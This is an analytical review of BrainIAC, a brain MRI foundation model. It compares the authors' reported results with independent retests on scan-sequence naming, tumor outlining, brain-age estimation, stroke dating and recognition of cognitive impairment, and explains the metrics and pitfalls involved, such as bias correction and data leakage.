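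These results only partly support the authors' finding that BrainIAC beats MedicalNet. Frozen BrainIAC did better than frozen MedicalNet in all eight tasks that Gulluk and colleagues report in detail. In tests by Pang and colleagues, MedicalNet did better with linear probes on IDH mutation, cognitive impairment and age, and it also did better at outlining tumors. Neither group had an obvious stake in which of these two older models did better.

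Other groups tested BrainIAC on narrower questions. Hollet and colleagues tested frozen BrainIAC and BrainDINO with the same procedure, but only for IDH mutation. *Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI* (2026) compares frozen BrainIAC and three other pretrained encoders with a network trained from scratch. *BrainWorld* (2026), which concerns scans of brain activity, also uses features from frozen BrainIAC for comparison.

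The closest any of these groups came to fine-tuning BrainIAC was a July 2026 study from Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. Mouheb, Mosquera Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Foundation Models Generalize on the African Brain?*, had no model of their own to promote. They tested BrainIAC on recognizing dementia in scans from Nigeria and the United States, first frozen and then with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged but adds a small, trainable correction to some of the encoder's tables of weights:

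W′ = W + BA

W is the original table, and B and A are two narrow tables whose product has the same dimensions as W. If W is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 weights. If B and A are each 8 numbers wide on the narrow side, together they have 12,288 weights, about 2% as many as W. The network's behavior can change, but far less freely than in full fine-tuning.

LoRA raised BrainIAC's average AUC by only 0.01 on each dataset. Mouheb and colleagues suggest that they may have had too little data for it to help more. Each round of training used half of a dataset, either 25 scans from Nigeria or about 48 from the United States. For tumor outlining, they kept the encoder frozen and trained only a decoder. None of these outside groups fine-tuned the whole of BrainIAC, so the authors' main results still lack a direct independent check.

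## Naming the scan type and outlining tumors

Two of BrainIAC's seven tasks are naming a scan's sequence and outlining a glioma, which a trained person can do by eye. Because the image contains the answer to both, a low score suggests a problem with the model or how it was tested. A low score on predicting survival or a mutation could instead mean that the scan doesn't contain enough information.

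### Why scans need naming

Hospitals have no standard scheme for naming sequences, as Braeker, Schmitz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Classifying the Acquisition Sequence for Brain MRIs Using Neural Networks*. One might write "T1 post", another "T1 +C", and a third only a series number. This slows the move of neural networks from research to the clinic, because they often need particular sequences as input. If BrainIAC's IDH task receives a plain T1 scan instead of T1CE, the network still produces a prediction, without a warning.

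A person could correct the names by looking at the scans, but doing this for tens of thousands of them would be slow. In *Brain MRI sequence and view plane identification using deep learning*, Ali (2024) calls identifying the sequence a necessary step before any automated diagnosis and suggests using software to label large online collections.

T1 and T1CE are the hardest sequences to tell apart. The brain's fluid-filled spaces are dark on T1 and bright on T2, and FLAIR suppresses their signal, so those three sequences differ in every patient. T1CE differs from T1 only because of the injected gadolinium, which brightens blood vessels and any tissue it leaks into, including many tumors. If a tumor takes up little gadolinium, the two images look much alike. Skull stripping makes them even harder to distinguish because it removes tissue outside the brain that also brightens, such as the lining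 of the nose.

### The authors' results

The scans came from the 2023 edition of BraTS, the tumor-outlining contest. The preprint's set had about 5,880 images, split evenly among four sequences, so random guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 25%.

The published model identified the scan type with 90.8% accuracy when trained on 10% of the training data and 97.2% when trained on more, according to The Brighter Side of News. With one labeled example per sequence, its accuracy was 53%, about twice the rate of guessing.

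For the preprint's model, Tak and colleagues also give the scores of the comparison models:

| Training scans | BrainIAC | From scratch | MedicalNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (10%) | 86.4% | 79.0% | 74.2% |
| 3,000 (60%) | 97.1% | 96.3% | 93.4% |

All three models leveled off at around 3,000 scans. By then BrainIAC led the network trained from scratch by 0.8 points, or about 7 of the 876 test images. When the task was only to tell T1 from T1CE scans, BrainIAC stayed ahead until the models had 80% of the training data. So pretraining reduced the number of labels needed for this task but hardly raised the best score. That reduction matters less here than on other tasks, because these labels are quick to make.

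These scores probably overstate how well BrainIAC would sort hospital archives. BraTS scans come already aligned, resampled and skull-stripped, and the preprint had no external test set for this task. BrainIAC can also only label a scan as T1, T2, FLAIR or T1CE, so it will give one of those labels even to a diffusion scan, a common type outside the four.

The task also doesn't require a foundation model. Ali reports 99.7% accuracy with MobileNet-v2, a small network for two-dimensional images. However, Ali's 12 classes were four sequences in three viewing directions, and none of the sequences was T1CE, so the test left out the hard pair. *Performance of Large Language Models in Recognizing Brain MRI Sequences* tested three chatbots from 2024 or 2025 on 30 images with contrast and 100 without. ChatGPT-4o recognized 28 of the 30 images with contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29 and Claude 4 Opus 24. Together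 they made only one error on the images without contrast. The images were different from BrainIAC's, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that general-purpose systems can handle most of the problem.

### Two retests that disagree

Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on top of frozen encoders to identify a scan's MRI sequence, using up to 3,853 BraTS 2023 scans, and tested them on 971 others. BrainIAC's AUC, averaged over the sequences, was 0.835 with 10% of the training scans and 0.960 with all of them. With the full training set, the other 3D models, BM-MAE and BrainMVP, scored 0.992 and 0.943. Both 2D models, BrainDINO and DINOv3, scored about 1.000 at every training-set size. DINOv3 was trained on ordinary photographs, so an encoder evidently doesn't need training on brain scans to detect differences in contrast.

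Gulluk and colleagues also froze BrainIAC, and measured an AUC of 1.000.

Part of the difference is probably the amount of training data. Gulluk and colleagues trained each classifier on about 28,000 scans, more than seven times as many as Wu and colleagues had at most. Their mix of scans also made the hard pair count for much less. All 1,106 of their T1CE scans came from two collections of tumor patients, while most of their plain T1 scans came from people without tumors. Imagine a classifier that could recognize a T1-type image of a tumor patient but could only guess whether it showed contrast. Of the 34,203 scans that were not T1CE, only the 1,106 plain T1 scans of those same patients would confuse it. Its AUC for T1CE would be

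1 − ½ × (1,106 ÷ 34,203) ≈ 0.98

BrainIAC did better than that, so its features must separate the pair to some extent. But a near-perfect score was easy to get. In the test by Wu and colleagues, every scan came from a tumor collection and half were T1 or T1CE, so this shortcut would not have worked. Their lower figures better indicate how readily a small classifier can identify the sequence from BrainIAC's frozen features.

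### From block features to an outline

To outline a tumor, the UNETR decoder has to turn the encoder's 216 tokens into a decision on each of 884,736 voxels.

The decoder starts by putting the tokens back in their original positions, which gives a grid of 6 × 6 × 6 cells with 768 numbers in each. A layer of trained filters splits every cell into eight smaller ones, making the grid 12 cells wide. Three more doublings widen it to 24, 48 and then 96 cells, where each cell is one voxel. During these steps, the decoder mixes in tokens from earlier layers of the encoder and, at the end, the original image. Its last layer gives each voxel a score between 0 and 1, and the voxels above a cutoff, usually 0.5, form the outline.

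The decoder also receives the image, so it can learn to find some edges without using the encoder's output. A Dice score therefore measures the encoder and decoder together, even when the encoder is frozen.

*Deep learning in MRI‐guided radiation therapy* defines the three nested regions that BraTS scores often cover. The whole tumor includes all of the tumor's visible spread. The tumor core is a smaller region inside it, and the enhancing tumor is the part of the core that shows up strongly with contrast.

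### How well BrainIAC outlines tumors

The Brighter Side of News reports that the published BrainIAC reached a Dice score of 0.51 after training on one labeled sample, but gives no score for larger training sets. If the predicted and true outlines each held 1,000 voxels, they would share 510. The network would miss about half of the tumor, and about half of what it marked would be healthy tissue.

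*Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MR imaging with artificial intelligence* (2025) counts a Dice score of 0.5 as "good detection" and 0.7 as "excellent detection". Those labels describe finding the tissue, and agreement between two human raters, which ranges from 0.74 to 0.85, is a better standard for outlining it. A score of 0.51 is impressive from a single example, but a doctor would have to redraw the outline.

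(An unrelated model for outlining lesions interactively, described in *BrainIAC: Interactive 3D Brain Lesion Segmentation* (2026), has the same name. Its Dice scores say nothing about this one.)

Comparing BraTS scores across papers is risky. *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* found 24 foundation models with results on BraTS data, but their developers used different editions of the dataset, and newer editions contain more training scans. Comparing models within one study is safer.

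Mouheb and colleagues trained their decoder for frozen BrainIAC to outline whole tumors from FLAIR scans alone. They did the same with 3DINO, a general model for 3D medical images, and trained a U-Net, a standard outlining network, from scratch. The scans came from BraTS-Africa (collected at sub-Saharan hospitals) and a Dutch glioma dataset.

| Scans from | Training scans | BrainIAC | U-Net from scratch | 3DINO |
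|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 73 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Netherlands | 75 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Netherlands | 700 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

With about 75 training scans, BrainIAC beat the U-Net on one dataset and tied on the other. Its scores also varied less between random splits of the data, by 0.02 to 0.03 compared with 0.08 to 0.09 for the U-Net. But the U-Net was a weak baseline. On the African scans, its score fell to 0.21 when Mouheb and colleagues used all four sequences, although these contain more information than FLAIR alone. 3DINO is a more informative comparison. It scored well above BrainIAC on both small training sets, even though it is not a brain model. With 700 training scans, all three models scored nearly the same, and BrainIAC's 0.80 was within the human range.

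Wu and colleagues tested outlining on other kinds of tumor, including meningioma, which grows from the membranes around the brain. With 800 training cases, frozen BrainIAC scored 0.469 on the tumor core and 0.413 on the enhancing tumor, while BrainDINO scored 0.714 and 0.729.

The other was metastases, tumors that have spread to the brain from elsewhere in the body. These are often small, and the Dice score punishes small errors on small targets. If a network outlines a cube three voxels wide but places it one voxel to the side, the score is 0.67. The same slip on a cube 30 voxels wide costs almost nothing, giving 0.97. With only 19 training cases, the models scored as follows:

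| Model | Pretraining | Whole tumor | Core | Enhancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainIAC | Matching crops | 0.537 | 0.524 | 0.481 |
| BM-MAE | Reconstruction | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.451 |
| BrainMVP | Reconstruction | 0.560 | 0.545 | 0.462 |
| DINOv3 | Ordinary photographs | 0.580 | 0.563 | 0.461 |
| BrainDINO | Matching crops and predicting hidden blocks | 0.711 | 0.690 | 0.666 |

Oddly, BrainIAC did worse on meningiomas with 800 cases than on metastases with 19. The tumors differ, but a shortage of labels can't explain this, and some details of the set-up may have hurt BrainIAC's performance.

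One difference is how the scans were fed into the models. Wu and colleagues used the same first-layer weights for all four sequences, so that layer gives the same result as it would for one blended image. If that layer stayed frozen like the rest of the encoder, BrainIAC's features could not show whether a bright spot came from the contrast-enhanced scan (T1CE) or from T2. That distinction matters because enhancing tumor is defined as tumor that brightens with contrast. BrainDINO had a small trainable layer for mixing the sequences.

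Wu and colleagues also stopped training the 3D models after 100 rounds, although their schedule shrinks the training steps gradually over 1,000. I calculate from the usual formula that the steps would still have been about 91% of their original size, so these models probably missed the fine adjustments that come late in training. The input sizes differed too, with BrainIAC receiving cubes 96 voxels wide and BrainDINO receiving slices of 256 × 256 pixels.

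This makes the gap of 0.25 to 0.32 on meningiomas a poor estimate of how much worse BrainIAC's features are, but it doesn't show that BrainIAC would have caught up.

### Whole crops and fine boundaries

BrainIAC's pretraining may also suit outlining tumors less well than it suits classification. If the software shifts one copy of a crop and blurs the other, the edges in the two copies no longer line up, but SimCLR still trains the encoder to give both the same summary. This favors summaries that omit the exact positions of boundaries. The training also doesn't directly reward keeping that information in the tokens for individual blocks.

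Reconstruction, the method behind BrainG3N, does reward recording exact positions, because the network has to fill in the brightness values of hidden blocks. If the edge of a fluid-filled space runs from a visible block into a hidden one, the network has to use the exact point where the edge leaves the visible block to continue it correctly. A feature that recorded only the presence of fluid would lead to errors along the whole edge.

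Results from models other than BrainIAC give some evidence for this. In *A generalizable structural brain MRI foundation model via dual-priority federated pretraining*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven networks on 20 datasets. Among the publicly released models, VoCo, which learned by matching, had a better average rank over all 20 datasets than S3D, which learned by reconstruction (3.80 against 4.35, where 1 is best). But on the five outlining datasets, S3D tied for first place with BrainFedFM, the team's own model, which also learned by reconstruction.

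Pretraining of any kind made less difference to outlining than to classification. BrainFedFM beat a network trained from scratch by 14 points of balanced accuracy on classification, but by only 2 points of Dice (72.8% against 70.7%) on outlining. Yu and colleagues suggest that outlining depends more on precise boundaries and on the expert outlines used in training, so general features contribute less. With a quarter of the labels, BrainFedFM's lead in Dice grew to about 10 points, so pretraining helped more when outlines were scarce.

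Kaczmarek and colleagues found that their SimCLR model beat networks trained by reconstruction, but they tested prediction tasks, not outlining, so their result is compatible with this explanation. The metastasis scores fit it less well. BM-MAE and BrainMVP both learned by reconstruction, yet neither beat BrainIAC by more than about 0.02 on any region, and both did slightly worse on the enhancing tumor. BrainDINO's much larger lead must come partly from other differences, which could include its extra round of pretraining on enlarged slices, meant to capture fine structures, and its more favorable test set-up.

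## Estimating brain age and the time since a stroke

BrainIAC's two regression tasks are estimating a person's age in years and the number of days between a stroke and a scan. Hospitals record every patient's age, so labels for the first task are plentiful. Because the true age is already known, researchers are interested in the difference between it and the estimate.

### Brain age and the gap

A brain-age model learns to predict calendar age from scans of people presumed healthy. In the older method that *Rate of brain aging associates with future executive function* describes, software first measures features such as gray matter volume and cortical thickness, and a statistical model predicts age from the measurements. Deep networks such as BrainIAC can work from the scan itself. Researchers then apply the trained model to a new person and calculate

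gap = predicted age − calendar age

*Attributing Cohen's d* (2026) gives the example of a 50-year-old with a predicted age of 55, a gap of five years. Researchers usually compare the average gaps of groups. If the gap is larger in patients with a disease than in healthy people of similar age, researchers take it as a sign that the disease speeds up aging. In a child, a positive gap may mean only that the brain is maturing early.

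Considerable evidence links the gap to health. *Covariance Eigenspace Provides Latent Attribution of Longitudinal Effects in Brain Age Gap* (2026) cites "Brain age predicts mortality", by Cole and colleagues, and a study by Elliott and colleagues that linked an older brain age in midlife to cognitive decline. According to *Disentangling Neurodegeneration with Brain Age Gap Prediction Models* (2025), the gap is larger than normal in Alzheimer's disease and after traumatic brain injury. *Association of Brain Age, Lesion Volume, and Functional Outcome* (2023) reports that stroke patients with younger-looking brains had better outcomes. But *Brain age trajectories and cognition after stroke in two longitudinal cohorts* (2026) calls the measure's value for predicting cognition after a stroke unclear.

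A single scan can't show how fast a person is aging. A 60-year-old with a gap of five years may have aged quickly since 50, or may have had an unusual-looking brain since childhood. Two scans of the same person, taken years apart, help distinguish these cases. *Brain-PACE* (2026) presents a network that estimates the pace of aging from such pairs. In one group, the average pace was 0.995 years of brain aging per calendar year, with a standard deviation of 0.46.

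Accuracy is also a flawed goal, because a model that predicted everyone's calendar age perfectly would give sick and healthy people alike a gap of zero and be useless for detecting disease. *Disentangling Neurodegeneration with Brain Age Gap Prediction Models* cites a study in which a model with a moderate fit to healthy people's ages gave a more clinically useful gap than one with a tighter fit. A low error in years therefore doesn't establish that BrainIAC's gap would be medically useful. Establishing that would require comparing the gaps of patients and healthy people.

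Large errors in predicted age can hide the effect of disease. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned seven networks to predict age in adults aged 19 to 80. Their best network came within five years of the true age for only 54.5% of people and missed by more than 13 years for one person in ten. A five-year gap between predicted and true age therefore means very little in a single patient. Group averages are more reliable. If individual gaps have a standard deviation of 9 years, the average over 100 patients has a standard error of 0.9 years, so a difference of several years between two groups of that size would be clear.

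Image quality can also affect the gap. In the preprint, Tak and colleagues found that brain-age estimates were particularly sensitive to artificially uneven brightness. When Wu and colleagues strongly changed the contrast of their test scans, the average error of one model, BM-MAE, rose from 9.1 to 34.6 years. Replacing a hospital's scanner might change its patients' gaps without any change in their brains.

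### The pull toward the average

Brain-age models tend to overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of old people. Training favors predictions with low expected error, so when a scan is ambiguous, the model learns to guess near the middle of the ages in its training data.

Suppose a model's predictions for healthy people follow the line

predicted age = 10 + 0.8 × calendar age

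A healthy 30-year-old gets a prediction of 34, a gap of +4, while a healthy 70-year-old gets 66, a gap of −4. If a researcher compared 70-year-old patients with 30-year-old volunteers, the patients' brains would seem to be aging more slowly, even if the disease had no effect.

*Federated Learning for MRI-based BrainAGE* (2025) describes a standard correction. Researchers fit a straight line that predicts the gap from calendar age, then subtract the line's value from each person's gap. In the example, the line is

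expected gap = 10 − 0.2 × calendar age

A 70-year-old with a predicted age of 70 has a raw gap of zero. The expected gap at that age is −4, so the corrected gap is +4, which means the brain looks older than those of most healthy 70-year-olds.

The correction uses the person's true age, so it can make a poor model look accurate. For example, if a model predicts an age of 50 for every scan, its gap is always 50 minus the true age, which the fitted line predicts perfectly. After the correction, everyone has a gap of zero, even though the model used no information from the scans.

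### Why an error in years needs an age range

The MAE, the average size of the misses, depends heavily on who is in the test set. Suppose the ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80. A program that ignores the scan and always answers with the median, 50, will miss by anything from 0 to 30 years, with an average of 15. If the ages are spread evenly from 9 to 11, always answering 10 gives an average miss of half a year. In general, for an even spread,

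MAE of guessing the median = (oldest age − youngest age) ÷ 4

A mean absolute error of 3 years would be good in the first group but six times worse than guessing in the second.

*NeuroAtlas* (2026) shows the same effect in real data, with models that predict age from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Always guessing the average age of the training data gave an error of 4.63 years in one group of people and 18.33 years in another. A model called BIOT had errors of 3.99 years in the first group and 11.98 in the second. BIOT therefore improved on guessing by less than a year in the group where its error was smaller, and by more than six years in the other.

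A score called R² builds this comparison in:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from always guessing the mean)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than guessing the mean, and negative for a worse one. Pang and colleagues report R² alongside the mean absolute error (MAE), which makes their brain-age results easier to interpret than most.

### The authors' results

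In the preprint, Tak and colleagues took their 1,072 external test scans from four collections whose participants differ widely in age. ABCD is a large American study that recruited children aged 9 or 10. LONG579 contains scans of children aged about 5, 7 and 9, Pixar contains scans of children aged 3 to 12 and some adults, and IXI contains scans of adults. When the team grouped the test scans by age, the oldest group was 30 to 40.

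The external test set may include many children, so an error of 4 or 6 years could be good or poor, depending on the mix of ages. Suppose three-quarters of a test set were children aged 9 to 11 and the rest were adults spread evenly from 20 to 40. Always answering "10" would be off by an average of half a year for the children and 20 years for the adults, or 5.4 years overall. If nine-tenths of the set were children, the same answer would be off by only about 2.5 years on average.

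Comparing models on the same scans avoids this problem, and BrainIAC did well in that comparison. With 20% of the training data, or 775 scans, the preprint's version had an external error of 3.95 years (95% interval 3.78 to 4.13), compared with 6.89 years for the network trained from scratch and 7.61 for MedicalNet. Tak and colleagues found a similar pattern when they scored the four collections separately, so the lead didn't come from ABCD alone.

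The published version had an error of 6.55 years on the external set with 20% of the training data, according to The Brighter Side of News, which reports that the other models did worse. That error is two-thirds larger than the preprint's 3.95 years in the same setting, and only slightly smaller than that of the preprint's network trained from scratch. The brain-age task used almost the same number of T1 scans in both versions, 6,250 in the preprint and 6,249 in the published one.

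The change of network may be part of the reason, since the published encoder's coarser voxels make slight thinning of the brain's outer layer harder to detect. The team may also have divided the scans differently, and a different mix of ages would change the error even if the networks were equally good.

### Retests with a frozen encoder

The table compares the authors' results with the retests, all of which kept the encoder frozen.

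| Test | Encoder | Ages in the data | MAE in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, external set, 20% of the training data | Fine-tuned | Children and adults | 3.95 |
| Published version, external set, 20% of the training data | Fine-tuned | Children and adults | 6.55 |
| Published version, as quoted by Gulluk and colleagues | Frozen | Not given | 7.51 |
| Retest by Gulluk and colleagues | Frozen | 5 to 98 | 7.33 |
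| Retest by Pang and colleagues | Frozen | 2 to 39 | 4.05 |
| Retest by Wu and colleagues | Frozen | Under 10 to over 70 | 19.40 |

Gulluk and colleagues measured an error of 7.33 years for BrainIAC's frozen features, which is better than it looks because the ages ranged from 5 to 98. If the ages were spread evenly, guessing the median would miss by about 23 years on average, so BrainIAC removed roughly two-thirds of that error. On the same scans, BrainSegFounder had an error of 8.90 years, MedicalNet 12.54 and the team's own encoder 4.43. Only 43% of the scans came from healthy people. Many of the others showed Alzheimer's disease or other conditions that can make a brain look older, so some of each model's error may reflect illness.

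Pang and colleagues measured a much smaller error, 4.05 years, but on a much narrower range of ages, 2 to 39. If those ages were evenly spread, always guessing the median would be off by about 9 years on average. BrainIAC reduced that error by a little over half, a smaller proportion than in the test with the larger error.

Pang and colleagues got the 4.05-year error with a linear probe, which predicts age from a weighted sum of BrainIAC's features. They then tried nearest neighbors, a method that finds the training scans with the most similar features and averages those people's ages. The error fell to 3.14 years and R² rose from 0.76 to 0.82. The frozen features evidently hold information about age that a weighted sum can't fully extract.

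Even so, a vision transformer that Pang and colleagues trained from scratch did better, with an error of 2.68 years. Frozen MRI-Core, a foundation model for MRI in general, also did better, with an error of 2.76 years from a linear probe and 2.51 from nearest neighbors. The from-scratch network had the advantage of adjusting all its weights, and it had over 2,000 labeled scans to learn from. BrainIAC is supposed to do well with fewer. With a linear probe, its error was 7.51 years after training on 8 labeled scans, 5.52 after 32 and 4.48 after 128, which is within half a year of its error with the full training set.

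The 19.40-year error that Wu and colleagues reported for BrainIAC is about what guessing the median age every time would give if ages were spread evenly over 78 years. Increasing the number of labeled training scans from 144 to 1,440 only reduced BrainIAC's error from 20.26 years to 19.40, while BrainDINO's fell from 7.33 to 5.54. BM-MAE, the next best of the five models, had an error of 9.12 years.

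BrainIAC had the worst overall score, but among people aged 30 to 49 its error was slightly lower than BrainDINO's. A possible explanation is that BrainIAC's predictions clustered around the middle of the age range, which would make them accurate for middle-aged people but inaccurate for children and old people.

BrainIAC's features must carry more information about age than this score implies, because the other two retests found plenty of it using the same frozen encoder. Wu and colleagues also used IXI, LONG579 and Pixar, three of the four collections in the BrainIAC paper's external set, so the gap between 7.33 and 19.40 probably comes mostly from how the teams ran their tests.

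Other pretrained models have failed in the same way. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned networks on a quarter of the labels for people aged 0 to 85, and those pretrained on pooled data had root mean squared errors of 23 to 27 years. (This measure gives large errors more weight than the MAE does.) If the ages were evenly spread, always guessing the mean would give an error of about 24.5 years. The team's own model, BrainFedFM, had an error of 11.1 years.

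Tests that keep the model's weights frozen may also put BrainIAC at a greater disadvantage on brain age than on other tasks. Among the tasks on which Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BrainDINO, only age prediction clearly improved, and it did so even with a tenth of the labels.

A hospital that only wanted to estimate brain age could use a dedicated model instead. *Brain-PACE* reports that one such model had an error of 2.64 years on its own test data and about 2.2 years in two other studies. Its error was higher, at 3.06 years, for people with mild cognitive impairment, as expected if their brains look older than their age. *Diffusion deep learning for brain age prediction and longitudinal tracking* (Zapaishchykova, Tak and colleagues, 2024) describes another specialized model, from Kann's laboratory, for children through adulthood. None of the studies discussed here tested these models and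 BrainIAC on the same scans, so the figures don't show which is most accurate.

### Dating a stroke

Despite its name, BrainIAC's "time-to-stroke prediction" task estimates how long ago a patient had a stroke. Every patient in the task has already had one, so the network learns what stroke damage looks like as it ages and doesn't learn which healthy people will have a stroke.

A scan gives some indication of when a stroke happened. In the weeks after a stroke, swelling goes down and the body clears away dead tissue, often leaving a fluid-filled cavity. The surrounding brain may shrink. These changes slow over time, so a stroke from two years ago can look much like one from three years ago.

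The Brighter Side of News lists the task but gives no score for it. The main evidence is therefore Wu and colleagues' retest on ATLAS, a public set of stroke patients' brain scans in which experts have outlined the damage by hand.

The times in ATLAS are skewed, with a few very long intervals that could dominate the training. To limit their influence, Wu and colleagues trained each frozen encoder's output network on a compressed scale:

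compressed time = ln(1 + days)

On this scale, mistaking day 1 for day 3 is as large an error as mistaking day 100 for day 201, because 1 + days doubles in both cases. The researchers then converted the predictions back to days and calculated the MAE, which counts a 50-day error the same whether the stroke was recent or old.

With 21 training scans, BrainIAC's average error was 56.2 days, compared with 55.4 for BM-MAE and 56.6 for BrainDINO. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference among the models pretrained on MRI, whether they used 21 scans or more. DINOv3, which was pretrained on ordinary photographs, did clearly worse. Its error with the full training set was 77.2 days, compared with 49.5 for BrainDINO, so pretraining on brain scans seems to have helped.

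Adding more labeled scans did little to reduce the error. BrainDINO's error was lowest, at 46.7 days, with 40% of the training scans, and the slight rise after that is within the margin of error. The full training set had only about 210 scans, so it is hard to tell whether the models had reached the limit of what the images show or needed far more examples.

Whether an error of 50 days is good depends on the spread of the intervals. If they ran evenly from 0 to 200 days, always predicting 100 would give an average error of 50 days. The long intervals in ATLAS make that comparison too simple. A few old strokes can also account for much of the average error, so the MAE alone can't show whether a model dates recent strokes well.

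Yu and colleagues ran four regression tests, which included the same kind of task on a later release of ATLAS, as well as predicting brain age and disability in multiple sclerosis. On average across the four, networks pretrained on pooled data had errors 15% larger than a network trained from scratch, even with full fine-tuning, while BrainFedFM's errors were 12% smaller. BrainIAC was not tested, but the result is a reason not to assume that pretraining always helps when a model predicts a number.

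Nothing in the ATLAS results supports the suggestion in The Brighter Side of News that tools like BrainIAC could give stronger guidance "when time matters, like after a stroke." Doctors usually give clot-dissolving drugs within 4.5 hours of a stroke's onset, and in selected patients they can remove a clot mechanically up to about 24 hours after onset. Fifty days is more than 250 times the usual window for the drugs.

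The type of scan is also wrong for an emergency. When a patient wakes up with symptoms and nobody knows when the stroke began, doctors can compare a diffusion scan, which shows damage within minutes, with a FLAIR scan, where damage usually takes hours to appear. Damage visible only on the diffusion scan is probably recent enough to treat. BrainIAC's pretraining included no diffusion scans. An estimate that is off by several weeks might still help researchers tell a month-old stroke from a years-old one in archived scans with missing dates.

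## Recognizing cognitive impairment and dementia

The "dementia risk" in Mass General Brigham's announcement refers to distinguishing people who already have mild cognitive impairment from healthy people. The scans came from OASIS-1, a public collection, and BrainIAC reached an AUC of 0.88 with the full training data, according to The Brighter Side of News. The team added this task for the published version.

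### Recognizing a condition and forecasting one

The network learned from these scans what a brain looks like after cognitive impairment has begun. This differs from predicting dementia risk, which is the chance that someone without dementia will develop it within some period, such as five years.

Recognizing impairment and estimating the risk of developing it are related, because brain changes begin before symptoms do. The hippocampus, which is needed to form memories, shrinks early in Alzheimer's disease, so a healthy person with a small hippocampus may be at higher risk. But some people naturally have a small hippocampus. Mild impairment can also come from depression, poor sleep or medication, and some people recover from it.

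To train a model to forecast dementia, researchers need scans of many people who don't have it and records of what happened to them over the following years. If 2% of a group develop dementia each year, following 1,000 people for five years yields only about 96 cases. Some participants will die or drop out, and researchers can't just count them as healthy. The model's forecast also has to be more accurate than one based on age and a short memory test, which cost far less than an MRI scan.

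The Alzheimer's study ADNI scans the same people repeatedly. Gulluk and colleagues used about 25,000 pairs of earlier and later ADNI scans to train a separate network that generates an image of a person's future brain. They tested it on 64 people whose scans were not used in training. The predicted changes appeared in the right places, mainly the fluid-filled ventricles and the grooves of the brain's surface, but were too small. For every year of aging requested, the generated brain looked only 0.27 years older. The network forecasts anatomy, so forecasting a diagnosis would require another step.

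### What OASIS-1 contains

OASIS-1 holds 436 T1 scans of 416 people aged 18 to 96. Its labels come from the Clinical Dementia Rating, for which a clinician interviews the person and someone who knows them well, then rates memory, judgment and everyday functioning. The overall rating is 0 for no dementia, 0.5 for very mild, 1 for mild, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe. The rating doesn't identify the cause of the symptoms.

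Different papers label the same patients differently. *BrainDINO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the rating to divide 235 people from OASIS into 100 with dementia and 135 without. Pang and colleagues also used 235 OASIS-1 scans, but called the condition cognitive impairment. The impaired people in OASIS-1 have diagnoses ranging from very mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease. If the BrainIAC team used all of them, its "mild cognitive impairment" group included some people with clear dementia, which is easier to recognize.

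With only 235 labeled people, any test set is small. Wu and colleagues tested on 40 people, 11 of them impaired. Pang and colleagues divided the scans into five groups of 47 and tested on each in turn. The Brighter Side of News doesn't give the size of BrainIAC's test set, but if the team set aside a fifth of the people for testing, the 95% interval around the model's score of 0.88 would run from about 0.77 to 0.99.

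Age is another concern. All 100 impaired people in OASIS-1 were over 60, while its healthy volunteers include young and middle-aged adults. Neither Pang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report matching the groups for age. Suppose 35 of the 135 healthy people were under 60. A program that could spot those 35 and guessed about everyone else would have an AUC of

(35 × 1 + 100 × 0.5) ÷ 135 ≈ 0.63

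without detecting any sign of disease. This wouldn't account for a score of 0.88, though smaller age differences among the older people could add to it. A simple check would be to report how well age alone separates the groups.

### Retests with a frozen encoder

Every retest in the table kept BrainIAC's encoder frozen, and every one scored it well below 0.88.

| Test | Question | Encoder | AUC |
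|---|---|---|---|
| Published version, OASIS-1 | Impaired or healthy | Fine-tuned | 0.88 |
| Wu and colleagues, OASIS, 10% of labels | Impaired or healthy | Frozen | 0.687 |
| Pang and colleagues, OASIS-1, nearest neighbors | Impaired or healthy | Frozen | 0.597 |
| Pang and colleagues, OASIS-1, linear probe | Impaired or healthy | Frozen | 0.529 |
| Wu and colleagues, ADNI | Alzheimer's disease or normal | Frozen | 0.725 |
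| Wu and colleagues, ADNI | Mild impairment or normal | Frozen | 0.588 |
| Gulluk and colleagues, several collections | Stage of dementia | Frozen | 0.626 |

Pang and colleagues' linear probe on BrainIAC's features did barely better than guessing and identified only a third of the impaired people. Its AUC hardly rose with more labels, from 0.568 with eight examples of each class to 0.571 with 32. The scans do contain relevant information, since frozen MedicalNet reached 0.684 and a vision transformer trained from scratch reached 0.666, but the probe couldn't extract much of it from BrainIAC's features.

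The OASIS result from Wu and colleagues looks better, but it is weak evidence because the test included only 11 impaired people and 29 healthy ones. The 95% interval around the score of 0.687 runs from roughly 0.49 to 0.88, or from chance to the score reported in the BrainIAC paper. In the same test DINOv3, the network trained on photographs, scored 0.329, which is far worse than chance. A test of 40 people can easily produce such a result by accident.

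Fine-tuning may explain part of the gap between 0.88 and these scores. Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning didn't help BrainDINO recognize mild impairment in ADNI, and with a tenth of the labels it lowered the AUC from 0.652 to 0.579. But BrainDINO's frozen features were already fairly good at this, and BrainIAC's leave more room for improvement. The from-scratch score of 0.666 roughly indicates what training every weight on OASIS-1 achieves without pretraining. If BrainIAC's pretraining raises that to 0.88, the benefit is large, but nobody outside the team has yet reproduced the 0.88 score.

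### How repeat scans inflate a score

In the ADNI data that Wu and colleagues used, each person had an average of nearly six scans, taken over a period of up to three years. A person's diagnosis rarely changes in that time, and the folds of each person's brain are almost as distinctive as a fingerprint.

Suppose a researcher shuffles all the scans and sets aside a quarter for testing. If a test scan comes from a person with six scans, the chance that the other five are also in the test set is about 0.25⁵, or one in a thousand. The network has therefore almost certainly trained on another scan of that person, labeled with the same diagnosis, and can give the right answer just by recognizing the brain. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test cases gets into the training. The network's score then drops on new patients.

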